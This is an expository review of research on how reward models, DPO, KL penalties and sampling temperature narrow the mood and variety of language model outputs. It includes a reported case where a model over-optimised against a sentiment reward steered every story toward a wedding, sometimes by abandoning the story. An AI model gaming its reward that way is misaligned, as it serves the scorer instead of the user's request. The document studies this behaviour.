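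The reversal is evidence against the simplest explanation, that a reward model scores happy words higher whatever the user asked for. These models could reward grim words when the prompt clearly called for them. But many requests for fiction leave the mood open, and one-word answers don't show what a reward model favours in a whole story. A search over longer replies did find similar asymmetries.

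Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that the question developers ask human raters may contribute. In psychology experiments, people tend to weigh good features when choosing an option and bad features when rejecting one. Developers usually ask which response is better, so raters may pay more attention to differences in good qualities than in bad ones.

### Love or freedom

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had the same ten reward models score words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 positively framed prompts, the models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the models built on Gemma did. Negatively framed prompts reversed the difference.

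The original Llama and Gemma base models already showed this pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words. Christian, Thompson and colleagues also trained new reward models from different base models, using identical preference data and settings. The difference appeared again and was hard to train away, so a reward score reflects pretraining as well as the judges' choices.

Love and freedom are both pleasant, so the inherited difference is in which pleasant thing a model ranks highest. The study didn't test whether a general liking for pleasant words also passes from base model to reward model. That seems plausible, because web text tends to be positive and two recent base models gave optimistic judgments before any tuning. If so, removing cheerful choices from the preference data would not remove all of the reward model's positivity.

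### A preference for the familiar

Judges may also choose a response because it is the kind of text they expect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people come to like what they have met before and tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. Their model splits the reward into two main parts:

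$$r = u + \alpha \ln b + \varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the response's real usefulness, $b$ is the probability a base model assigns to the response given the same prompt, used as a proxy for familiarity, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward, and later optimisation can amplify this advantage.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The estimate was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero. When $\alpha$ is 0.57, a response whose log-probability is one unit higher than that of an otherwise equal response has a 64% chance of being preferred.

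Answers matched for correctness can still differ in other ways. A well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, in which case $\alpha$ partly reflects real quality. It may also reflect raters' preference for warmth, if the more predictable answers in HelpSteer were warmer.

In the token search, Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that more common words scored significantly higher in all ten reward models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, but in only two after they controlled for sentiment. When the prompt asked for the "worst" thing, this held in seven models before the adjustment and eight after. With positive prompts, a preference for common words can therefore be mistaken for a preference for pleasant ones, or the reverse.

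Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how closely rewards tracked a response's likelihood under one language model relative to others. This relative likelihood explained about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, but between 4% and 16% for individual models.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace repeated story details to training data. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using five prompts no more specific than "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse featured in 51.2% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary English novels.

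The fourth model belonged to the Olmo 3 family, so they could search its training data. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining data. They were more common in the stories used for post-training, especially in the later stages:

| Stage | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

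The rising share points towards preference data, but about 70% of the affected stories were in the SFT data. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the accepted response in each preference pair. If the rejected responses mention lighthouses equally often, the pairs give the model no reason to favour lighthouses. Comparing accepted with rejected responses would test the preference-data explanation more directly, as would sampling stories from the checkpoints before and after DPO.

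Typicality bias doesn't easily explain these details. A preference for text to which a base model assigns high probability should favour common names, but "Elara" was almost absent from the pretraining data. A name that is rare overall could still be likely after a request for a story, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't sample from a base model to check this.

They speculate that the cause is different. Many of the other stories in the post-training data contained adult content or copyrighted characters, so tuning may have pushed the model towards the safest examples. That would fit their sample story, which is gentle and inoffensive but not especially cheerful. Its character Elias is "composed of salt, solitude" and the ticking of gears.

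### Pleasant, familiar and harmless text

A judge who likes pleasant text, one who likes familiar text and one who avoids harmful text may all choose the same reply to an ordinary question, but their choices should differ more on dark fiction.

| What judges prefer | Story about a funeral | Story about a murder | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant text | less grief, more comfort | a happier outcome | happier, but plots can still vary |
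| Familiar text | conventional grief | conventional menace | more alike |
| Harmless text | grief largely unchanged | less violence and hostility | varied within safe subjects |

A preference for pleasant text best fits the book reviews. Llama-2-13b-chat usually praised even books that most readers disliked, whereas a preference for familiar text would favour negative reviews of those books. Popular books don't separate the two explanations if most of their reviews are favourable, because either preference would then produce unanimous praise. The smaller share of the model's reviews that dealt with killing fits a preference for harmless text.

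A preference for pleasant text does not explain the Olmo 3 story continuations well, because they had slightly less warmth than human writing as well as less anger. Avoiding harmful text could explain the drop in anger, but most of that drop happened during SFT, before the model saw any preference pairs. A preference for familiar text might explain why DPO added neutral narration, since neutral sentences were already the most common kind after SFT. However, sentences expressing surprise and curiosity were the second most common, and DPO roughly halved them.

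Readers' preferences may have had little to do with the Olmo result, because many of the DPO pairs simply treated a response from Qwen3 32B as better than one from a much smaller model. If Qwen3 32B narrates more neutrally than the smaller model, DPO would have trained Olmo to do the same.

### Do tuned models judge the way they write?

Other pairs in the Olmo 3 data came from a GPT model's judgments. This could create a loop in which tuning makes a model favour predictable text and the model passes that preference on when it judges training data for other models. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested the first step with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each checkpoint wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

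Tuning made the writing more predictable. When scored with the other family's base model, stories from the tuned OLMo-2 models were 7.0–9.2% less surprising per token than stories from the OLMo-2 base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24–25%. In both families, nearly all of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

To measure taste, Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge two stories, asked which was better and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They estimated how much predictability affected the choice, controlling for difference in length. By their estimates, no tuned judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, but the data do not rule out growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about five points on the pairs that differed most.

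The OLMo-2 base model already favoured the more predictable story by about 2.5 points on an average pair, and the study could have missed a doubling of that preference. Zephyr's base model showed no such preference. These results count against the idea that SFT and DPO make a judge strongly prefer predictable text, at least in small models. They don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' explanation, which concerns human raters.

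Tuning did disrupt the judges in another way. When asked which story was more creative, Zephyr's SFT model chose a version with the words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. Both base models passed this check, and every tuned model passed when asked which story was better. The wording of the question can evidently matter a great deal when a model supplies the preferences.

Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictable text would be hard to distinguish from a preference for stories from one stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to use a single Zephyr model to build pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Raising the temperature made the stories less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a map shows a river that the next line describes as gone for centuries. When they chose the least predictable of the model's ordinary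 stories, some of those also made little sense. If predictable text is often more coherent, some of the typicality bias estimated from HelpSteer may be a reasonable preference for coherent text.

### Retraining on matched pairs

None of these studies changes the emotional content of preference data and then retrains a model on it, which would be the most direct test. One could start from the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint and run DPO only on pairs whose two responses have about the same valence. A second run would use an equally large random sample of pairs, to control for the smaller dataset. Further runs could instead use pairs whose responses are similar in predictability or in harmful content. Each resulting model would continue the same stories several times.

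If a preference for pleasant text causes the positivity bias, matching for valence should reduce the bias compared with the random sample. If the generated texts were still as similar to one another, something else would have to explain the loss of variety. The most obvious candidate is predictability, which the run matched for predictability would test. The matching would have to score a story's events separately from the assistant's friendly remarks around it, because the votes on Chatbot Arena concern only the assistant's manner.

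Such a test would also remove some preferences worth keeping. When a user writes about a death in the family, the kinder of two replies is often the better one, and a model trained only on matched pairs would have fewer chances to learn that.

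## How optimising a reward narrows the range of outputs

A tuned model can give the same kind of answer almost every time, even though most datasets show only a mild preference for pleasant text. This can happen because optimisation moves the model towards the mix of responses with the highest average reward, rather than matching the share of judges who chose each response. Even if judges prefer a response only slightly more often than its rivals, writing it instead of a rival still raises the average reward.

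### The reward and the KL penalty

RLHF usually trains the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses and changes the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. If training only maximised reward, the model would do best by always giving the top-scoring response. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate this with two responses, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, so a model that maximises reward alone never gives the second.

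Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model being trained gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the reference model does. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

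The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A response's share is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by the total $Z$ so that the shares add up to 1. We can check this by substituting it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Only the second term depends on the model being trained, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

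### Three endings for one story

Suppose a reference model gives a story a happy ending with probability 0.4, a bittersweet one with probability 0.3 and a tragic one with probability 0.3, and these endings receive rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, judges would prefer the happy ending to the tragic one only 73% of the time.

At β = 0.25, the multipliers are $e^4 = 54.6$, $e^2 = 7.4$ and 1. The products are 21.84, 2.22 and 0.30, which total 24.36. The happy ending's share is therefore 21.84/24.36, or about 0.90. The table gives the shares and the entropy of the mix at three values of β.

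| | Happy | Bittersweet | Tragic | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.57 |
| β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 1.39 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.05 | over 0.9999 | 0.00003 | 0.0000000015 | under 0.01 |

The penalty keeps the model from always writing happy endings. At β = 0.25, a model that did so would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.23, for a net score of 0.77. The optimal mix of endings scores 0.80, and the reference model scores 0.55.

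Comparing two responses shows why a 73% preference can become a 90% share. Their relative probability under the optimum is

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$. Training raises the judges' odds to the power $1/\beta$. For the happy and tragic endings, the odds are 2.7 to 1, and at β = 0.25 the formula raises them to the fourth power.

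A β of 0.05 is realistic. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) chose it for the main experiments in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* because it balanced performance against over-optimising the reward. At that setting, the formula raises the odds of winning a comparison to the twentieth power. Even a feature that won 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, about the most that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, would have its odds of appearing multiplied by about 124 at the optimum.

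Values of β from different studies aren't directly comparable, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If all three endings earned the same reward, the multipliers would cancel and the shares would stay at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for any β. In principle, then, rewarding something unrelated to mood, such as a story's word count, wouldn't change how often the model writes tragedies unless tragedies tended to be longer or shorter than other stories.

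### How DPO reaches the same optimum

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, derives the method from the same objective. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out the steps. Solving the formula for the optimum gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

The standard reward formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term $\beta \ln Z$ cancels. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the judges' choices by minimising

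$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO would give the three endings the same shares as RLHF at the same β.

Real preference data can make the DPO target more extreme. If one kind of response wins every comparison, $p$ is 1 and the reward gap that fits the data is infinite, so the optimum gives the losing kind zero probability at any β. This could matter for Olmo 3, which pairs large-model responses with small-model ones, because any trait that always distinguished the preferred model's responses from the other's would win every comparison. In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes infinite.

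### When the reference model already favours one answer

Even with a perfect reward model, the tuned model's choices don't generally match the judges'. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the judges' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. Xiao and colleagues show that the tuned model therefore matches the judges only if the reference model gives both responses the same probability. In their hypothetical example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the language model chooses apples by 90% to 10%. By the formula, a reference model that chose apples 79% of the time would produce this result. In the example of the three endings, the tuned model at β = 1 writes happy endings 3.6 times as often as tragic ones, although the judges' odds are only 2.7 to 1.

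Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one response almost no probability and tuning can't restore it. When they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this imbalance. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if every token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response 1,024 times less likely.

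This is weaker evidence about moods than about single responses. A model can word a tragic ending in countless ways, and the share of tragic endings is the total probability of all those wordings. One wording may be a thousand times more probable than another while tragic and happy endings remain about equally common overall.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the optimum no longer depends on the reference model and each output's share is proportional to $e^r$. The three endings would then have shares of 51%, 31% and 19%, and the ratio of happy to tragic endings would equal the odds that judges prefer the happy one. A plain entropy bonus also encourages gibberish, so their practical version applies it only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model.

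In their tests, the new method cut the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the closer match didn't make Llama-2-7B's output more varied in every setting. At β = 0.1, the entropy was between 0.82 and 0.90 with the new method, compared with 0.92 with ordinary RLHF.

### A target with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the optimum itself tends to have a single peak. On this view, the objective causes the loss of variety, so even a perfect optimiser would produce uniform text.

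This can happen in two ways. The first is the exponential effect in the example of the endings, where modest differences in reward become huge differences in probability when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β on the paper's project page. At that value, even a 51% preference would multiply the odds by about $10^{17}$.

The second involves equal rewards, which are common in RLVR because every correct answer scores the same. Training then leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers where the reference model put them. If the SFT model wrote 99 happy endings for each tragic one, a grader that checked only spelling would preserve that ratio, and lowering β wouldn't help. To make two endings equally common, the rarer one needs a higher reward:

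$$r(b) - r(a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

In the original example at β = 0.25, the tragic ending would need a reward about 0.07 higher than the happy one. GX-Chen and colleagues base their remedy on this condition, raising the rewards of good but unlikely responses. They also warn against relying on the forward KL divergence, which measures the gap in the other direction. In reinforcement learning, it can also lead to a single peak, despite its reputation for preserving variety.

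*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This appears to contradict the earlier conclusion, but both results follow from the same formula. At β = 0.05, the tragic ending keeps a positive probability, but only about one story in 650 million would have it.

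A stronger objection is that real training may stop well short of the optimum. Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 has no KL penalty, which amounts to setting β to zero. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), this can push all the probability onto the highest-scoring response. Yet the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model lost only 5% of Base's variety at that stage. In the Think branch, whose models reason at length before answering, variety rose by 4% of Base's level.

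The Think branch had already lost 62% at SFT, which does not maximise a reward. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that loss to the training examples, which came from only two teacher models. The formula therefore gives the direction in which a reward pushes a model, but the loss of variety also depends on the data and on how long training lasts.

### Does the KL penalty make summaries neutral?

In the formula, the reward moves the model and the KL penalty holds it back. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to maximising average reward, and holds that the penalty only opposes this pressure. Krasitskii and colleagues argue instead, in their August 2026 study of summaries, that the penalty is the main cause of neutral text. The table shows their results by β.

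| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Fall from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | 65% |

They conclude that DPO flattens sentiment less than PPO does. This holds at the two β values tested with both methods, where sentiment variance fell about twice as much under PPO. But PPO at β = 0.05 kept more variance than DPO did at any setting, so the ranking depends on β.

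Under both methods, the variance moves further from the SFT model's 0.210 as β rises, although a very large β should return it to that value.

The formula doesn't strictly rule this out, because the variance could fall before it rises again. Suppose the reward model scores a vivid, accurate summary highest, a neutral one slightly lower and an overheated one lowest, and that the SFT model writes mostly overheated summaries and almost never vivid ones. A very small β would favour the vivid summary, a moderate β the neutral one and a large β the overheated one. But even here, neutral summaries would become more common only because the reward model scores them above overheated ones. If all three kinds scored equally, the penalty would leave the SFT model's mix unchanged.

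#### What the attribution scores measure

To support their explanation, Krasitskii and colleagues split the training objective into the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's clipping term, which limits the size of each update. They then estimated how each part affected the probability of emotional words. They report that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on these words. But each part's figures add up to 1 separately, so 82% is the share of the penalty's own influence that was negative. That share was 58% for the reward and 75% for clipping. These percentages can't be used to compare the sizes of the three parts' effects.

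In their earlier paper, which does make that comparison, Krasitskii and colleagues attribute 62% of the suppression to the KL penalty, 28% to the reward and 10% to clipping. In the paper's more detailed scores, the reward raises the probability of both positive and negative words, and the penalty lowers it. We would expect this if the reward had made emotional words more common than in the SFT model, but the summaries ended up less emotional than the SFT model's. Once an emotional word is rarer than under the reference model, the penalty should raise its probability.

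The two papers also give different figures without explanation. For PPO at β = 0.1, the August study gives a variance of 0.121, while the earlier paper gives 0.51 in one table and 0.121 for its standard RLHF model in another. According to the August study, summaries written in new words lose more sentiment variance than summaries that are copied from the source or mix the two, but its table gives them the highest variance of the three, at 0.208.

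#### A weaker penalty on emotional words

Krasitskii and colleagues then weakened the KL penalty on words that a sentiment list or classifier marked as emotional. The summaries became more expressive, as would be expected if the penalty had been suppressing those words. The variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 when the penalty was 30% weaker, and to 0.167 when it was halved. Overlap with the human-written reference summaries fell by at most half a point.

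By these figures, the change recovered 42% and 52% of the variance lost since SFT, although the study reports reductions in drift of 18% and 22%. The study's human judges rated these summaries 2.9 for expressiveness on average, compared with 2.1 for ordinary RLHF and 3.4 for SFT.

This is the best evidence for their explanation, since it comes from varying the supposed cause and measuring the effect. But a weaker penalty only lets the model optimise the reward more freely. If the reward model gave emotional words lower scores, weakening the penalty should have made them rarer. The result therefore suggests that the reward model gave emotional words higher scores, which leaves the neutrality of the ordinary RLHF summaries unexplained.

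#### Other tests of the penalty

Two other studies found the pattern the formula predicts. *SuperHF* (2023) replaced reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training on feedback. Without a KL penalty, the model's completions became very similar to one another, but with a coefficient of 0.35 they stayed almost as varied as the base model's and earned slightly less reward. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) used PPO and found that raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made a 2-billion-parameter model's output more varied and lowered its reward.

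Kirk and colleagues found the reverse when they used PPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts at four values of β between 0.01 and 1. Higher values produced summaries that were generally worse and varied less for the same post. Leaving the SFT model unchanged would have kept its variety, so PPO probably wasn't reaching the optimum. All three studies measured variety in wording or meaning, not in sentiment.

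The β a researcher sets may not stay fixed during training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that early RLHF code adjusted β during training to reach a target KL divergence. Older versions of TRL, the software library that Krasitskii and colleagues used, included such a controller. If it was active, their three PPO runs may have differed less than their labelled β values. But this would tend to make the results similar, which doesn't explain a steady fall, and DPO showed the same trend without such a controller.

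The evidence that the KL penalty caused the flattening is weak so far. Reporting the average reward and KL divergence of each run would help to settle the question, because neither can rise as β rises at the true optimum. If both fell in these runs, the loss of sentiment might be a real feature of the reward model and the data. If the divergence grew, the training didn't do what the formula describes.

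### How a low sampling temperature favours the common form

The settings used to generate text can narrow the output without any further training. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the single most likely option, even if that option belongs to a group that is less likely overall.

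Suppose happy endings take one form, with a probability of 40%, and unhappy endings take ten forms, with a probability of 6% each. At a temperature of 1, most endings are unhappy. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before renormalising, which gives 0.16 for the happy form and 0.0036 for each unhappy one. The happy share becomes 0.16/(0.16 + 0.036), or about 82%. It would be 60% at a temperature of 0.7 and 33% at 1.2. This shift does not depend on a judge or reward model favouring happiness. If sad endings had the single standard form instead, a low temperature would make the stories sadder.

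The example treats the ending as one choice among eleven, but language models apply temperature to each token. Suppose the first word of the last scene determines whether the ending is happy (40%) or unhappy (60%), and the ten unhappy endings diverge only later. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.16 and 0.36, and after rescaling to sum to one, the happy share falls to 31%. The effect on mood therefore depends on where in the text the alternatives diverge, which makes it hard to predict for real stories.

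Temperature also adds to the effect of tuning. If each ending is again a single choice, sampling from the optimal model at temperature $T$ gives shares proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\, e^{r(y)/(\beta T)}$$

A temperature of 0.5 therefore has the same effect on the reward term as halving β, and also squares the reference probabilities. In the example with three endings and β = 1, this temperature raises the happy share from 58% to 78% and cuts the tragic share from 16% to 6%.

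Studies of tuned models use widely different temperatures. Li and colleagues used 1.2 and Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, but each study used the same temperature for all its checkpoints, so temperature alone can't explain why the tuned models differed from their base model. Temperature can still change the size of the difference, because a low temperature has more effect when some options are already much more likely than others.

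## Whether the narrowing is mode collapse

"Mode collapse" was first the name of a fault in image generators. A generative adversarial network learns to make pictures that fool a second network, and it sometimes settles on the few kinds of picture that work. Researchers now use the term for language models too, but they define it differently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies it to any loss of variety after reinforcement learning, whether beneficial or harmful. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses it for a model that has converged on a small region of outputs with high rewards. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the model with a target and counts it as collapsed only if its outputs resemble one another more than the target's do. By that test, some models are instead too varied.

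People use the term for three different changes. In repetition, the model gives nearly the same response each time it receives the same prompt. In convergence, it gives similar responses to different prompts. In a plain shift, the responses move somewhere new but stay as varied as before, so nothing has collapsed. Each predicts something different about mood:

| Change | Two stories from one funeral prompt | A funeral story and a wedding story | Average valence |
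|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | same mood | moods still differ | can stay the same |
| Convergence | moods can differ | funeral no sadder than wedding | can stay the same |
| Plain shift | differ as much as before | differ as much as before | moves |

Repetition removes the variance of valence within prompts, convergence removes the variance between prompts, and a plain shift changes only the mean.

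Nobody can tell from one story whether a model's narrowed emotional range is mode collapse. As *Evaluation Blindness* points out, each output of a collapsed model can be good, so scoring outputs individually won't reveal the collapse. It also matters which property the outputs share, because stories that all feature a lighthouse can still differ in mood, while stories with unrelated plots can all end in quiet contentment.

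### Stories that ended in weddings

The clearest emotional case comes from OpenAI. While Paul Christiano worked there, researchers accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story opening the model received, its continuation ended up at a wedding party. The story usually led there plausibly, but at least once the model ended it with a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The only known source is a second-hand account without figures, and the researchers tried only prompts from a fiction dataset.

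In this narrowing, outputs converge and become more positive on average. They don't have to repeat each other, because a thousand wedding scenes can have different guests and speeches.

The reward explains why every prompt led to text about weddings. A sentiment score doesn't depend on the prompt, so the same kind of text scores highest whatever the user asked for. With a weak KL penalty, the model puts nearly all its probability on that kind of text. The scorer probably also gave weddings higher scores than other pleasant events.

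An assistant's reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so the highest-scoring reply to a request for a ghost story should still be a ghost story. This makes responses to different prompts somewhat less likely to converge, but the assistant can still repeat itself when given the same prompt, because each prompt can have a single highest-scoring response. Convergence across prompts is also more likely when the prompts leave the mood open. If the reward model scores pleasant text even slightly higher, it will push all the stories written for such prompts towards a pleasant mood.

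### The dispute over text-davinci-002

In 2022, a post about text-davinci-002, an instruction-following OpenAI model, spread the term "mode collapse" among people who study language models. When the post's author asked "Are bugs real?", the model tended to reply that there was no single answer and that each person had to decide. If the author edited the middle of a reply, the model often still ended with the same sentence. Asked for a random number up to 100, an early base model called davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the answer about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

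The examples made the model look more rigid than it was. A reader checked the probabilities and found that the model began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "There", the usual first word of the evasive answer, 36% of the time.

The post's original title blamed RLHF, but its author later corrected this. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with SFT, using demonstrations written by people and model outputs that raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. RLHF could still be an indirect cause, because earlier tuned models wrote most of those outputs. If some of those models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits, much as Vicuna may have copied ChatGPT's.

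A later reply compared text-davinci-002 with its actual base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not show the preference for 97. Across several prompts for random numbers, no model consistently had the lowest entropy, and on one prompt the base model had the lowest. The reply found no strong reason why RLHF should cause more collapse than SFT. It argued that the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy near that of its reference model, while ordinary SFT has no such penalty.

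One critic objected that next-token entropy is the wrong measure, because a model's stories could all end in a wedding and still have high entropy if they got there in unpredictable ways. The critic also found text-davinci-003 far harder to steer than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry, with verse like that on greeting cards. This is one user's impression, but it concerns tone, unlike the random-number results. Those who wrote the reply later pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which showed that RLHF made the model's stated probabilities less accurate.

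The exchange established that a model can become very predictable without RLHF, and a controlled study has since supported this. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another family with published training stages. They used 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a prime number under 50, and wrote 100 lead-ins for each, ranging from a playful drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is".

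Which numbers the base models produced most often depended heavily on the lead-in. After SFT, the lead-in hardly mattered, and the shared distribution closely matched one that the base model had already produced for one lead-in. DPO and the final stage then raised the probability of the numbers that were already most likely. Those numbers ended up about 1.43 times as likely as in the base model for OLMo 2, and 1.28 times as likely for Tulu 3.

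This is convergence across different wordings of one request, which is partly desirable, since the result of a die roll shouldn't depend on the tone of the request. If stories work the same way, SFT would select one of the many moods available to the base model, and preference tuning would strengthen it. Samanta and colleagues could not test whether SFT makes this kind of selection on open-ended tasks, such as inventing a metaphor for time, because they couldn't find the matching distribution in the base model. On those tasks, they found that the later training stages concentrated probability on responses that SFT had already made common.

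### Counting distinct answers

Newer studies draw several full answers to each prompt and count how many are different. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, took ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu put two answers in the same cluster if enough of their letter pairs matched. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 clusters per question, and the tuned version averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1.0% of questions before tuning and 28.5% after.

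The size of this drop depends on the length of the answers, which Liu cut off at 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, the tuned model averaged 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens, 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Most of the repetition therefore seems to be in how the answers begin. But even at 200 tokens, 8% of questions still produced a single cluster, compared with about 0% for the base model.

The result also depends on how one decides whether two answers are the same. On the original 200 questions, models that test whether two answers imply each other produced between 4.7 and 5.4 clusters, more than letter pairs did. On the full set of 790 questions, however, a measure of similar meaning put all ten answers in one cluster for 79% of questions, compared with 40% for letter pairs.

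Users would want some of this repetition, because a factual question with one good answer should get that answer every time. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the tuned model gave the same answer ten times in slightly different words, which was that they pass harmlessly through the body. Such repetition would be a fault if the user had asked for a story, but Liu did not test stories.

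### Counting possible next words

A second approach measures how many directions the text could take at each step. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), Yang and Holtzman calculate a branching factor:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice of token $t$ given the text so far, computed with natural logarithms, and $N$ is the length of the response. Yang and Holtzman average this over sampled responses and then over prompts. A branching factor of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among three equally likely tokens. Small differences compound, so over ten tokens a branching factor of 3 allows about 59,000 sequences, compared with about 58 for a factor of 1.5.

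They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes the work, tuning sharply concentrates probability near the start of a response. This fits Liu's result, because answers with few possible beginnings will look alike when only the first 40 tokens are read. This concentration could matter for stories too, since the first lines often set the character, place and mood. The story that Hamilton and Mimno reprint introduces both the lighthouse and Elias by its second paragraph.

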